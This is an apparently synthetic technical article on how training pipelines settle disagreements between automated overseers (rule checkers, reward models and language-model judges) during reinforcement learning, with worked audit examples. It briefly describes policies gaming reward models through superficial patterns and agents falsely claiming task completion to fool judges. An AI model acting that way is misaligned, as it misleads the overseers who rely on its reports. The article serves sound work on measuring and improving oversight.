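# Escalation rules for disagreement between automated overseers during training

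## What the overseers are and what an escalation rule decides

In the reinforcement learning stage of training, a language model learns from scores on its own outputs. The model, here called the policy, writes several answers to each prompt, and the training program adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. Even a small experiment can produce tens of thousands of these answers, called rollouts. That is too many for people to grade, so developers use automated overseers: programs that check answers by fixed rules, learned models that return a score, and language models that read a rollout and give a verdict.

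Many pipelines use more than one kind of overseer. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the large language model of the same name, describes a reward system that uses all three. Two overseers scoring the same rollout will sometimes disagree, but the training program still needs a single number. An escalation rule states which cases get another verdict, who or what gives it, and how the result determines the rollout's reward or excludes the rollout.

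### One training step

Most open reasoning models rest on rewards of this kind combined with a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), according to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of overseer error. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, walks through one step of it. The program draws a batch of prompts, and for each prompt the policy generates a group of complete rollouts. Generation is the slowest part, because the policy writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The program stores the probability the policy gave to each token. An overseer then scores every rollout, and the program converts the scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$ of a group of $G$ rollouts into advantages:

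$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}, \qquad \bar{r} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} (r_j - \bar{r})^2}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean score, $s$ is its standard deviation, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The update makes a rollout's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. To keep one batch from changing the policy too much, the program compares each token's new probability with the stored one and stops rewarding changes beyond a limit, typically about 20% either way. It then updates the weights and copies them to the machines that generate text, so the next batch of rollouts comes from the changed policy.

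Suppose an overseer grades four rollouts, A to D, of which only A and D are correct. If it is accurate, it gives them rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. If the overseer's only mistake is rejecting D, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.433. If its only mistake is accepting B, they are 1, 1, 0, 1, with mean 0.75 and the same standard deviation.

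| Rollout | Truth | Advantage, no mistake | Advantage, D wrongly rejected | Advantage, B wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | +1 | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| B | wrong | −1 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| C | wrong | −1 | −0.58 | −1.73 |
| D | correct | +1 | −0.58 | +0.58 |

One wrong verdict flips the sign for that rollout, so the update pushes the policy in the wrong direction there. The wrong verdict also rescales the other three. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training models that use software tools, counts such sign flips separately when choosing a reward model, on the grounds that ordinary accuracy can hide them.

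Only reward differences within a group affect training, so if all four rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, whether or not the shared verdict was right. *GLM-5* uses the formula as written for reasoning tasks, with 32 rollouts per prompt. For agent tasks, it subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

### Checkers, reward models and judges

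A checker passes or fails a rollout by fixed rules. Some checkers extract the final answer, normalize its format and test whether it equals a reference answer. Others execute the rollout, by running a program against unit tests or putting a formal proof through a proof checker such as Lean. An answer checker ignores the reasoning, so a right answer reached through nonsense passes. It also recognizes only the equivalences written into its rules, so it can miss that two answers match. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of 0.5π against 90° and "3 hours" against "180 minutes". In a comparison in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), one strict script rejected the correct formula f(x) = 2x because the rollout had put it inside a typeset box, while a checker with better normalization accepted it. OpenAI's o3, used there as a judge, was the most permissive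 and gave credit to answers that listed only part of a required set.

Checkers usually add very little training time. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) timed training steps under several kinds of reward and found that steps with a simple text-overlap rule took 0.67% longer than steps with random rewards. Formal proof checking takes much longer. Early in the *JURY-RL* (2026) run, each step took 300 seconds, about 200 of which were spent checking 128 questions with Lean, compared with 180 seconds per step with a language model as judge.

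A reward model is a neural network, trained on human preferences or on labels, that returns a score without writing out any reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the common type, the outcome reward model, as assigning one number to the whole problem-solution pair. Such a model can score essays or advice that no checker could handle, but a developer has to choose a threshold before the score can count as a pass or a fail. *GLM-5* says these models give steady scores and make training efficient, but are easier to game because the policy can pick up superficial patterns that raise the score without improving the work. In the timings reported in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, the reward model added 8.28% to the time for each step.

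A judge is a language model that a developer has prompted or trained to evaluate a rollout and give a verdict, often after writing out some reasoning. It can work from a reference answer or from a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. In the rubric experiments in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet. A program then adds up the weights of the met criteria (some weights are negative) and divides the sum by the total positive weight, so a perfect response scores 1.

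*GLM-5* describes judges as harder to game than reward models but more variable. The evidence on gaming is mixed, as Huang and colleagues found that verifiers that wrote out their reasoning were generally easier to fool than those that gave only a verdict. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) nevertheless goes further towards using judges. Checkers still handle tasks that are easy to verify, but the policy itself replaces conventional reward models as the judge of everything else, and it is trained jointly in both roles. This saves human annotation, but a judge that shares its weights with the policy probably shares some of its blind spots.

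The cost of a judge varies greatly by model. On a fixed sample of medical tasks, Plesner and colleagues recorded costs per 1,000 tasks of $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, $0.45 for the open-weight Gemma 4 26B, and $0.08 for GPT oss 20B. Claude graded one criterion per call, while the other two graded up to three. Claude used about four times as many tokens as Gemma but cost 296 times as much, so most of the gap comes from the price per token. When the experimenters ran Gemma on their own hardware, it needed about half a second on an Nvidia H100 processor per rollout, or roughly 14 processor-hours for 96,000 rollouts.

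That figure leaves out the effect on the rest of the system. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that training with a 117-billion-parameter judge took 11.7 hours on five processors, one of them reserved for the judge, compared with 8.8 hours on four processors without it. The paper gives the increase as 33% in elapsed time, but processor-hours rose by 66%.

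### Two ways to be wrong

An overseer's false-positive rate is the share of wrong rollouts it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of correct rollouts it rejects. Youden's index, a common summary of the two, is one minus their sum. Published work often reports precision and recall instead. Recall is one minus the false-negative rate. Precision is the share of accepted rollouts that are correct, so it depends on how often the policy produces wrong rollouts as well as on the overseer.

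All of these assume a ground truth, and what counts as ground truth is partly a choice. Gupta and Joshi define errors against the reward the designer intended, so if the designer wants valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. In practice, overseers are usually measured against another overseer. Plesner and colleagues use strong "golden" judges, which they distinguish from an unattainable oracle that would always return the truth, and they note that agreement with a golden judge does not establish correctness.

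Answer checkers in mathematics err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues tested three widely used checkers and found precision above 99% and average recall of 86%, which fell to 78% on the hardest set of problems. Language-model judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one study in the survey by Gupta and Joshi found that a checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. These tendencies depend on the set-up. A unit-test suite with poor coverage accepts too many wrong programs, and one reward model in the same survey accepted only 2% of wrong responses but rejected 39% of correct ones.

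### Four choices

A pipeline acts on an overseer's output without a human reading it first. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) concludes that validity is a property of the judge combined with the rule that uses its score. The same two overseers can produce quite different training signals under different escalation rules. To be complete, a rule must specify what triggers escalation, who or what decides, what happens to the reward, and what is recorded.

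The trigger is the condition under which a rollout gets another verdict. It can be a disagreement, a low-confidence score, a particular type of task, or a malfunction. In *AgentOmnia*, a router uses the task's metadata to send each rollout to a checker, a rubric judge or both, and if the checker fails to execute, a language-model judge evaluates the rollout again. This fallback doesn't help when the checker runs normally but rejects a correct answer. Huang and colleagues instead send every rejection by the checker to a small model for a second opinion and let acceptances stand. This one-sided arrangement is an appeal, and theirs lengthened training by 25.7%. A trigger that fires often can also delay the other rollouts in a group, because the program cannot compute any of the group's advantages until every disputed reward in it is settled.

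The escalation rule also determines who settles the disagreement. In the appeal just described, the second model's verdict is final. Under other rules, the final decision goes to a stronger judge, a vote, or one of the overseers already in dispute.

How to set the reward when judges disagree is a separate question from which judge was right. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares averaging the judges' ratings, softening the reward, and dropping rollouts on which the judges differ too much. Any choice changes the group mean and so also affects the undisputed rollouts.

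The part of a rule that sets the reward can hide decisions that nobody would defend if they were written out. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) combines a rubric judge, which scores from 5 to 25, with a checker that returns 0 or 25, in a ratio of nine to one. If these are weights on a single rollout, a top mark from the judge and a fail from the checker give 22.5, whereas the judge's lowest mark and a pass give 7. The judge's score therefore far outweighs the checker's when the two conflict, although the report presents the checker as an objective anchor. If the judge fails to return a valid score, its part of the reward defaults to 0, which is below the worst mark it can give, so a technical fault counts against the policy.

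The choice developers most easily neglect is what to record. Verma recommends one log entry per rollout with the total reward, each component of it, flags for truncated or unreadable output, and the versions of the reward and parsing code. For an escalation rule, the most important components to log are each overseer's original verdict, whether the trigger fired, and who decided. Developers can't tell from the final reward alone how often the overseers disagreed.

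### A running example

The numbers in this example are invented, and later sections reuse them. A policy has produced 10,000 rollouts, of which 5,000 are correct. A checker and a judge each give every rollout a pass or a fail. The checker passes 4,300 of the correct rollouts and 20 of the wrong ones. The judge passes 4,500 of the correct rollouts and 484 of the wrong ones.

| Verdicts | Correct rollouts | Wrong rollouts | Total |
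|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 3,870 | 2 | 3,872 |
| Only the checker accepts | 430 | 18 | 448 |
| Only the judge accepts | 630 | 482 | 1,112 |
| Neither accepts | 70 | 4,498 | 4,568 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The checker's false-negative rate is 14% and its false-positive rate is 0.4%, close to what Huang and colleagues measured. The judge's rates are 10% and 9.7%, much better than those of the MATH-500 judge above. A training program has access only to the last column of the table, but it would need the split into correct and wrong.

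The overseers disagree on 448 + 1,112 = 1,560 rollouts. Because each verdict is pass or fail, exactly one overseer must be wrong each time, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If only disagreements trigger escalation, fresh verdicts would cost about $210 at the price Plesner and colleagues recorded for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about $1,330 for all 10,000 rollouts.

The overseers agree on the remaining 8,440 rollouts, but 72 of these are silent errors, in which both overseers reject a correct rollout (70 cases) or accept a wrong one (2 cases). A rule triggered by disagreement never escalates these errors, however strong the top judge is, so the policy trains on them uncorrected. Finding them takes an audit, which checks a sample of cases whether or not the overseers disagreed.

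Seventy-two in 10,000 is an optimistic figure because the example makes the two overseers err almost independently. The judge rejects 10% of the correct rollouts overall, and the same 10% of the correct rollouts that the checker has rejected. Real overseers' errors can overlap far more. When the language-model judges in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) were set to be strict, most of the other judges also rejected between 61% and 88% of the right answers that any one judge rejected.

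## Measuring each overseer's errors and finding out why they disagree

A developer can run a first audit before training starts. The starting policy answers a sample of training prompts, both overseers score the rollouts, and an auditor checks a random sample from each cell of the agreement table against the most trusted verdict available. Some methods estimate reliability without trusted labels, but they rely on assumptions about how the overseers' errors are related. The rollouts should come from the policy itself because published error rates depend on how the tested models wrote their answers and which mistakes they made, and the developer's policy may differ in both.

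### Sampling every cell

Suppose the auditor checks 200 rollouts from each cell of the running example. The results would look roughly like this:

| Verdicts | Rollouts in cell | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 3,872 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the checker accepts | 448 | 200 | 8 | 18 |
| Only the judge accepts | 1,112 | 200 | 87 | 484 |
| Neither accepts | 4,568 | 200 | 197 | 4,499 |

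The last column is the share found wrong in the sample, multiplied by the size of the cell. If $N_c$ is the number of rollouts in cell $c$ and $\hat q_c$ is the share of its sample that is wrong, the estimate of the checker's false-positive rate is

$$\frac{N_{\text{both}}\,\hat q_{\text{both}} + N_{\text{checker only}}\,\hat q_{\text{checker only}}}{\sum_c N_c\,\hat q_c} = \frac{0 + 18}{5{,}001} \approx 0.4\%$$

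which is the true rate. The weights matter. Without them, the auditor would divide the 8 wrong rollouts that the checker accepted by the 292 wrong rollouts in the sample, and get 2.7%.

The cell where both overseers accept may still contain errors, even though 200 checks found none. If $n$ independent checks find no errors, the exact 95% upper bound on the error rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is 1.5% for 200 checks. The cell's 3,872 rollouts could therefore include up to 58 false positives, in which case the checker's false-positive rate could be 1.5% instead of 0.4%. Checking 1,000 rollouts and finding no errors would lower the bound to 12 false positives. The cell where only the checker accepts contributes less uncertainty, because 8 errors in 200 checks give a standard 95% score interval of 2.0% to 7.7%, or 9 to 34 rollouts. If false positives are the main worry, most of the audit budget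 therefore belongs in the cell where both overseers accept.

These intervals assume that the checks are independent, but rollouts from the same prompt are not. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, found a correlation of 0.53 between errors within a group, using 24,998 groups of eight answers from a small Qwen model. By the usual formula for clustered samples, eight such rollouts carry as much information about the checker's errors as $8/(1 + 7 \times 0.53) = 1.7$ independent ones. Xin notes that some of the correlation may reflect hard prompts, but the interval has to widen either way. An auditor can avoid the problem by taking one rollout per prompt. The correction is smaller for *VeRA*, a system that generates variants of test questions. Its auditors found no errors in 209 generated questions, and *VeRA* (2026) gives an upper bound on the error rate of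 1.4% if all the questions are independent, or 2.0% if each of the 149 families of related questions counts once.

Xin also collected human labels in the way described here, from cases where four checkers agreed that an answer was correct, agreed that it was incorrect, or disagreed. The overall accuracy figures pool the 5,556 labels without weighting them. Small numbers are the main answer type in about 35% of the groups but make up 16% of the labels. The 75.9% accuracy for exact string matching therefore describes the labelled sample better than it describes the policy's output.

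The audit also needs reliable verdicts, and producing them takes most of the effort. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, built a set of 1,019 recordings of AI agents operating computers. Three people judged each recording independently, and two senior reviewers discussed every recording on which the three disagreed. The work took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per recording. Auditors should not see the overseers' verdicts while they work. In Xin's *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), two annotators judged 200 rollouts without seeing the checker's decisions or the labels assigned in advance. They gave the same label to all 200, but Xin warns that they may have shared a bias, so agreement between auditors is weaker evidence than it looks.

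### Why checking only the disagreements misleads

Auditing only the disagreements is a mistake, even though every case exposes an error by one overseer or the other. Medical researchers have made the same mistake when evaluating diagnostic tests, and they have studied its effects for decades.

One version of the problem is partial verification bias, which arises when doctors verify some test results more often than others. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers (91% sensitivity) and correctly clears 35 of the 60 patients without cancer (58% specificity).

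Both figures are far off. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes an early correction by Begg and Greenes, which applies the disease rate among verified patients with each scan result to all patients with that result. In this example, it estimates about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, which lowers sensitivity to 57% and raises specificity to 91%. This is the same weighting as in the audit above, and it works if the decision to verify depends only on the scan result. But a few cases can change the estimate substantially, because each cancer found among the normal scans counts as ten. With three such cancers instead of five, the estimated sensitivity would be 69%. The simulation study that supplies the example warns in its title against relying on such corrections when there are few false negatives.

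An audit of disagreements alone is worse, because it checks no agreeing cases and so leaves none to weight. Medical researchers do something similar in discrepant analysis. They run a new test and an imperfect older test on everyone, then use a third test to settle only the cases where the two differ. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, pointed out that this inflates estimates of the new test's sensitivity and specificity even if the third test is perfect. At the time, researchers widely used the method to evaluate DNA tests for chlamydia.

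In its guidance on diagnostic tests, the FDA, the US medical regulator, works through a case with 220 people. A new test and a comparison test agree on 211 of them, including 7 on whom both are wrong. If a perfect third test settles the other 9 and the researchers assume that every agreement is correct, the new test's sensitivity appears to be 45/46, or 98%. Its true sensitivity is 44/51, or 86%. The apparent agreement between the tests also rises from 95.9% to 99.5%, and the FDA notes that it would rise even if a coin flip replaced the third test. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate these rates from the disagreements alone, and says that researchers must also verify at least a subset of the agreeing cases.

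The running example can show how large the error may be during training. Take 298 of the wrong rollouts that both overseers reject, and suppose that both accept them instead:

| Verdicts | Correct rollouts | Wrong rollouts, original | Wrong rollouts, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 3,870 | 2 | 300 |
| Only the checker accepts | 430 | 18 | 18 |
| Only the judge accepts | 630 | 482 | 482 |
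| Neither accepts | 70 | 4,498 | 4,200 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The checker now accepts 318 of 5,000 wrong rollouts, so its false-positive rate is 6.4%. An auditor who checks every disagreement perfectly but trusts the agreements still finds only 18 false positives, counts 18 + 482 + 4,270 = 4,770 wrong rollouts, and estimates the rate at 0.4%, just as before. The only visible change is that both overseers now accept 4,170 rollouts instead of 3,872, which looks like a better policy. Checking a sample of 200 of those 4,170 would turn up about 14 wrong rollouts. The estimate would then be about 6%, with an interval of roughly 4% to 9.5% from the uncertainty in that group alone.

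Auditing only the disagreements can still show which overseer tends to be right in them. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) collected 168 cases in which the answer checker math-verify disagreed with OpenAI's o3. Human labels agreed with o3 in 94% of them, and the researchers chose o3 as their judge for evaluation. This result supports following o3 in such disagreements, but it doesn't measure o3's false-positive rate or how often both overseers accept the same wrong answer.

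The evidence is weaker still if the tie-breaker can also be wrong, as a stronger judge can. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports 86 conflicts between two tests for respiratory infections. A third test agreed with the newer of the two in 55 of them. The researchers still didn't change any results, because they had used the third test only on conflicts and it also makes errors.

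### Strict checkers and lenient judges

In the running example, some of the rollouts that only the judge accepts are correct and others are wrong, so this cell contains at least two different faults. A stronger judge might settle each case, but the same faults would produce the same disputes in the next batch. If the auditor records a cause for each disputed rollout, the developer can fix the common causes before the run.

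The easiest cause of disagreement to fix is a checker that rejects correct answers because of how they are written. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured this without human labels by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that don't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection had to be a mistake. Four widely used set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, counting only the answer forms each is supposed to handle. Two of the four are settings of the same library, math-verify, and they disagreed on half of the rewrites. With the library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

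Such tests find a checker's weak points, but they don't give its error rate in training, because a policy produces some variants more often than others. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of real outputs in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Correcting these errors mostly takes ordinary string cleaning. Other fields need a better test of equivalence. In an audit of 1,200 cases from scientific computing, *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* reports six false rejections, all of outputs that described the right surface with a different mesh of polygons.

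One of Xin's four set-ups had a different fault. Its parser failed on 12.7% of the rewrites, so it returned no verdict on them, but it judged all the others correctly. Missing verdicts need their own row in the agreement table. If the auditor counted crashes as rejections, a checker that always crashed would have a false-positive rate of zero. For unclear results, the FDA suggests calculating the error rates twice, counting those results once as positive and once as negative.

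To correct lenient judges, developers need to change what the judges read or how they are trained. Sun and colleagues tested 27 judges on their recordings and found that the judges accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones. Typically, a judge accepted an agent's false claim that it had completed the task, because the judges relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. On the 284 hardest recordings, the best judge scored below 70% and the average was 52%. Sun and colleagues then trained two smaller judges to catch false claims of success, and these came close to the most reliable models at a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the cost.

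But disagreement alone is not evidence of leniency. In a pilot study by Sun and colleagues, even the best judges disagreed with existing benchmarks' checkers on about a quarter of desktop tasks, and some of those disagreements may come from flaws in the checkers or the tasks. It is easier to tell whether a judge is too lenient or too strict when there is a stronger standard to compare it with. Gupta and Joshi report that a weak rubric judge, measured against a panel of frontier models, had a false-positive rate of 10.3% and a false-negative rate of 6.8% on medical rubrics, and rates of 19.8% and 4.4% on science rubrics.

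### Wrong reference answers

A wrong reference answer misleads every overseer that uses it. The checker and a judge using the same reference may both reject a correct rollout, which is a silent error. Suppose that in the earlier example of four rollouts, where A and D are correct, B matches a wrong reference. The rewards are 0, 1, 0, 0, so B gets an advantage of +1.73 and the update pushes the policy away from both correct answers. A stronger judge with the same reference would probably do no better. Auditors who see the reference, as Xin's annotators did, can make the same mistake, which is a reason to have at least some auditors solve the problem before seeing the reference.

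Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied the damage such references do. Earlier researchers had reported that a model trained on mathematics problems with supposedly wrong reference answers ended within 5% of one trained on clean data. Those answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and had failed a comparison with the original references. Zhu and Kang read 20 of them and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the reference listed only one, and in other cases the comparison had missed an equivalent form.

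They then re-verified the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, math-verify compared the supposedly wrong answers with the lists, and GPT-5 looked for matches that math-verify had missed. The researchers read samples of 100 and revised GPT-5's instructions until a fresh sample contained no errors, which puts the error rate below about 3%. The process removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems whose answers really were wrong.

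With these references, the trained model scored 9% lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean data, and about the same as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The wrong answers came from the model's own earlier outputs, so it could easily reproduce them and earned much higher rewards than on clean data. A rising reward therefore did not show that the model was learning. When a more realistic 10% of the references were wrong, the score was 1.5% lower on average.

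Human errors did similar damage. Zhu and Kang sampled 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them, or 62%. One researcher proposed each correction and another verified it. The five base models they tested were 5.7% to 12.1% more accurate when trained on the corrected examples than when trained on the originals.

Changing the training algorithm did not help much. Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO with half the references wrong, and all of them stayed 3.1% to 7.3% below GRPO on clean data. One variant adjusts rewards for a known error rate, but it did not close the gap even when given the true rate. Re-verification worked because, unlike an average error rate, it identifies which references are wrong and supplies the right answers.

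### Weak tests and unclear tasks

Weak unit tests mostly cause false acceptances. Gupta and Joshi report an audit by Rajan of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests for the fixes. An attacker found an incorrect fix that passed the tests on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single attempt, and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. Because the attacks were deliberate, these figures measure how many tasks are vulnerable rather than how often an ordinary policy passes with a wrong program.

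Zhang's study of MBPP, a set of short programming problems, is closer to ordinary use. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger test suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the larger suite had wrongly rejected the rest.

Adding tests is the obvious repair, but new tests can reject correct programs. In Rajan's study, 61.9% of the additional tests written by language models wrongly rejected the reference solution. Running each new test on a known correct program catches this fault. Zhang found that 16 sampled programs per task were enough to predict where weak tests would reward wrong code, and that repairing only the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives.

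Answer checkers can have loopholes too. One of Xin's four set-ups accepts numbers within 0.01% of the reference, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one from there up. Comparing whole numbers exactly fixes this. A second checker would expose the error only if it had a different tolerance. In Xin's study of rollout groups, two of the four checkers used the same 0.01% tolerance, and swapping one for the other changed the sign of the advantage on only about 0.01% of rollouts. Because they share that tolerance, their near-perfect agreement is not evidence that either is right about large numbers.

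In other cases both overseers' judgments are reasonable because the task is unclear. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that certifies answers to difficult exam questions. Of 105 certified answers, 9 did not match the answer key. A deliberately favourable review found all nine defensible and attributed the mismatches to differences in convention, interpretation or how the answer was extracted. Precision was therefore 91.4% when judged strictly by the key and 100% when judged by the favourable review. If careful auditors still disagree after seeing the same evidence, the developer should suspect that the task is unclear before blaming either overseer.

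The only real fix for a faulty task is to rewrite or remove it. Before any agent ran, Sun and colleagues had annotators screen one another's instructions for ambiguity and other faults, and only about 800 of roughly 1,500 passed. Rubrics need the same care. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on a health benchmark, compared with 35.9 when the rubrics were written with reference answers. In another, a strong judge applied its rubric well throughout training, but judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. Escalating to a stronger judge would not have helped, because that judge would only have applied the same bad rubric more accurately.

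### How the errors shift during training

An audit of the starting policy becomes outdated even if neither overseer changes. Suppose the policy in the original running example improves from 50% to 80% correct while every error rate stays the same. The rollouts that only the judge accepts would then include 1,008 correct ones and about 193 wrong ones. The judge would be right in 84% of these disputes, up from 57% at the start. A rule that sided with the checker in these disputes would therefore do much more harm than before, although the checker had not become less accurate. The FDA's guidance has a similar example, in which quadrupling the number of healthy people lowers one measure of agreement between two unchanged tests from 90.9% to 76.8%.

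Error rates can also change. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones, whose mistakes are probably more convincing. That comparison was between different models rather than stages of one training run, but there is some evidence from training too. Under a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited rubric items that the policy did not deserve grew from 39% to 65%, while a strong judge showed no such trend.

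Xin found that errors within a group were more correlated for a 7-billion-parameter policy (0.66) than for a 1.5-billion-parameter one (0.53). This is weak evidence, because the larger model's run was incomplete and used compressed weights. Not every fault grows during training, since the false positives from MBPP's weak tests did not increase over 800 steps in Zhang's experiment.

Before a run, a developer can get some warning of later errors by adding rollouts from a stronger model to the audit, as a rough stand-in for the later policy. Those results belong in a separate table, because the stronger model may make different mistakes from the later policy. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Without audits during the run, however, an error that grows between those measurements can cause harm before the second one.

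## Deciding whose verdict counts

Disagreements take the least work to settle when the developer decides in advance which overseer's verdict will prevail. This precedence rule requires no additional verdicts. Once an audit has estimated the overseers' error rates and how often they err together, the developer can calculate, before training starts, what each rule would accept.

### Five rules on the same rollouts

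The table applies four precedence rules to the running example, in which half of the 10,000 rollouts are correct. Under the fifth rule, a stronger judge decides the 1,560 disagreements. This judge is also invented. It accepts 95% of correct rollouts and 3% of wrong ones, and its errors are independent of the other overseers' errors. J is Youden's index, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate.

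| Rule | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | J | Judge calls | Stronger-judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker wins | 86.0% | 0.4% | 0.856 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge wins | 90.0% | 9.7% | 0.803 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Accept if either accepts | 98.6% | 10.0% | 0.886 | 5,680 | 0 |
| Accept only if both accept | 77.4% | 0.04% | 0.774 | 4,320 | 0 |
| Stronger judge decides disagreements | 97.5% | 0.3% | 0.972 | 10,000 | 1,560 |

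Under "accept if either accepts", the judge can't change the outcome once the checker has accepted a rollout, so the pipeline can run the checker on all 10,000 rollouts first and send the judge only the 5,680 rejections. This is called an appeal, and it produces the same final verdicts as running the judge on every rollout, with 43% fewer judge calls. "Accept only if both accept" allows the opposite saving, because the judge needs to see only the 4,320 rollouts that the checker accepted. An appeal doesn't reveal the 448 rollouts that the checker accepts but the judge would reject, so a developer who wants the full agreement table still has to run the judge on a sample of the checker's acceptances.

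Medical researchers use the same two rules for pairs of diagnostic tests. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* gives their usual names, "believe the positive" (either accepts) and "believe the negative" (both accept). *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* shows that if the errors are independent, the rates for "both accept" are the products of the separate rates, so the true-positive rate here is 0.86 × 0.90 = 0.774. Even without independence, according to *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, the false-positive rate of "either accepts" can't exceed the sum of the two separate rates, which is 10.1% here. The true-positive rate of "both accept" can't fall below the sum of the separate rates minus one, or 76%. Overlapping errors would therefore barely change these two figures.

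Overlapping errors can seriously weaken the fifth rule. If the stronger judge graded all 10,000 rollouts alone, J would be 0.92. Having it decide only the disagreements raises J to 0.972, because two overseers with independent errors are almost always right when they agree. This also takes less than a sixth as many calls to the stronger judge. In the altered version of the example, where both overseers accept 300 wrong rollouts, the rule's J is 0.912, slightly worse than the stronger judge alone.

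"Either accepts" has the highest J of the rules that use only the two original verdicts, but it also accepts 25 times as many wrong rollouts as "checker wins". The developer therefore needs to know whether J is the right quantity to maximize.

### Why J affects the speed of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the link between J and training. They assume that errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the rollout is correct. The average reward for a correct rollout is then the true-positive rate, and the average reward for a wrong one is the false-positive rate. The difference between them is J. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from both, which leaves the difference unchanged, and then divides by the standard deviation. With large groups, the average advantages therefore differ by

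$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sigma(p)}, \qquad \sigma(p) = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the policy answers this prompt wrongly, and $q = (1-p)\,\text{TPR} + p\,\text{FPR}$ is the share of rollouts that the overseer accepts.

To turn this gap into a learning speed, suppose a single number $z$ controls the policy's choice between right and wrong answers, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The average update to $z$ is proportional to the gap multiplied by $p(1-p)$, since the policy can learn only by comparing right answers with wrong ones. A small change in $z$ then changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. With $\eta$ as the learning rate, the result is

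$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J alone determines the direction. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, the policy drifts without learning. Rad and colleagues call the positive case "rate, not fate" because noise delays the policy but doesn't change where it ends up. By their rule of thumb, a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps.

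The equation applies to one prompt at a time, so training can make the model worse on some prompts even when the average is good. For example, J can be negative on a prompt with a wrong reference answer, whatever the audit found for the whole dataset.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They treated unit test verdicts as correct and flipped some of them at random. They ran each setting five times, with eight rollouts per prompt, and measured how many of 594 other problems the trained model solved on the first attempt. Before this training, the model solved 12.8%.

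| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
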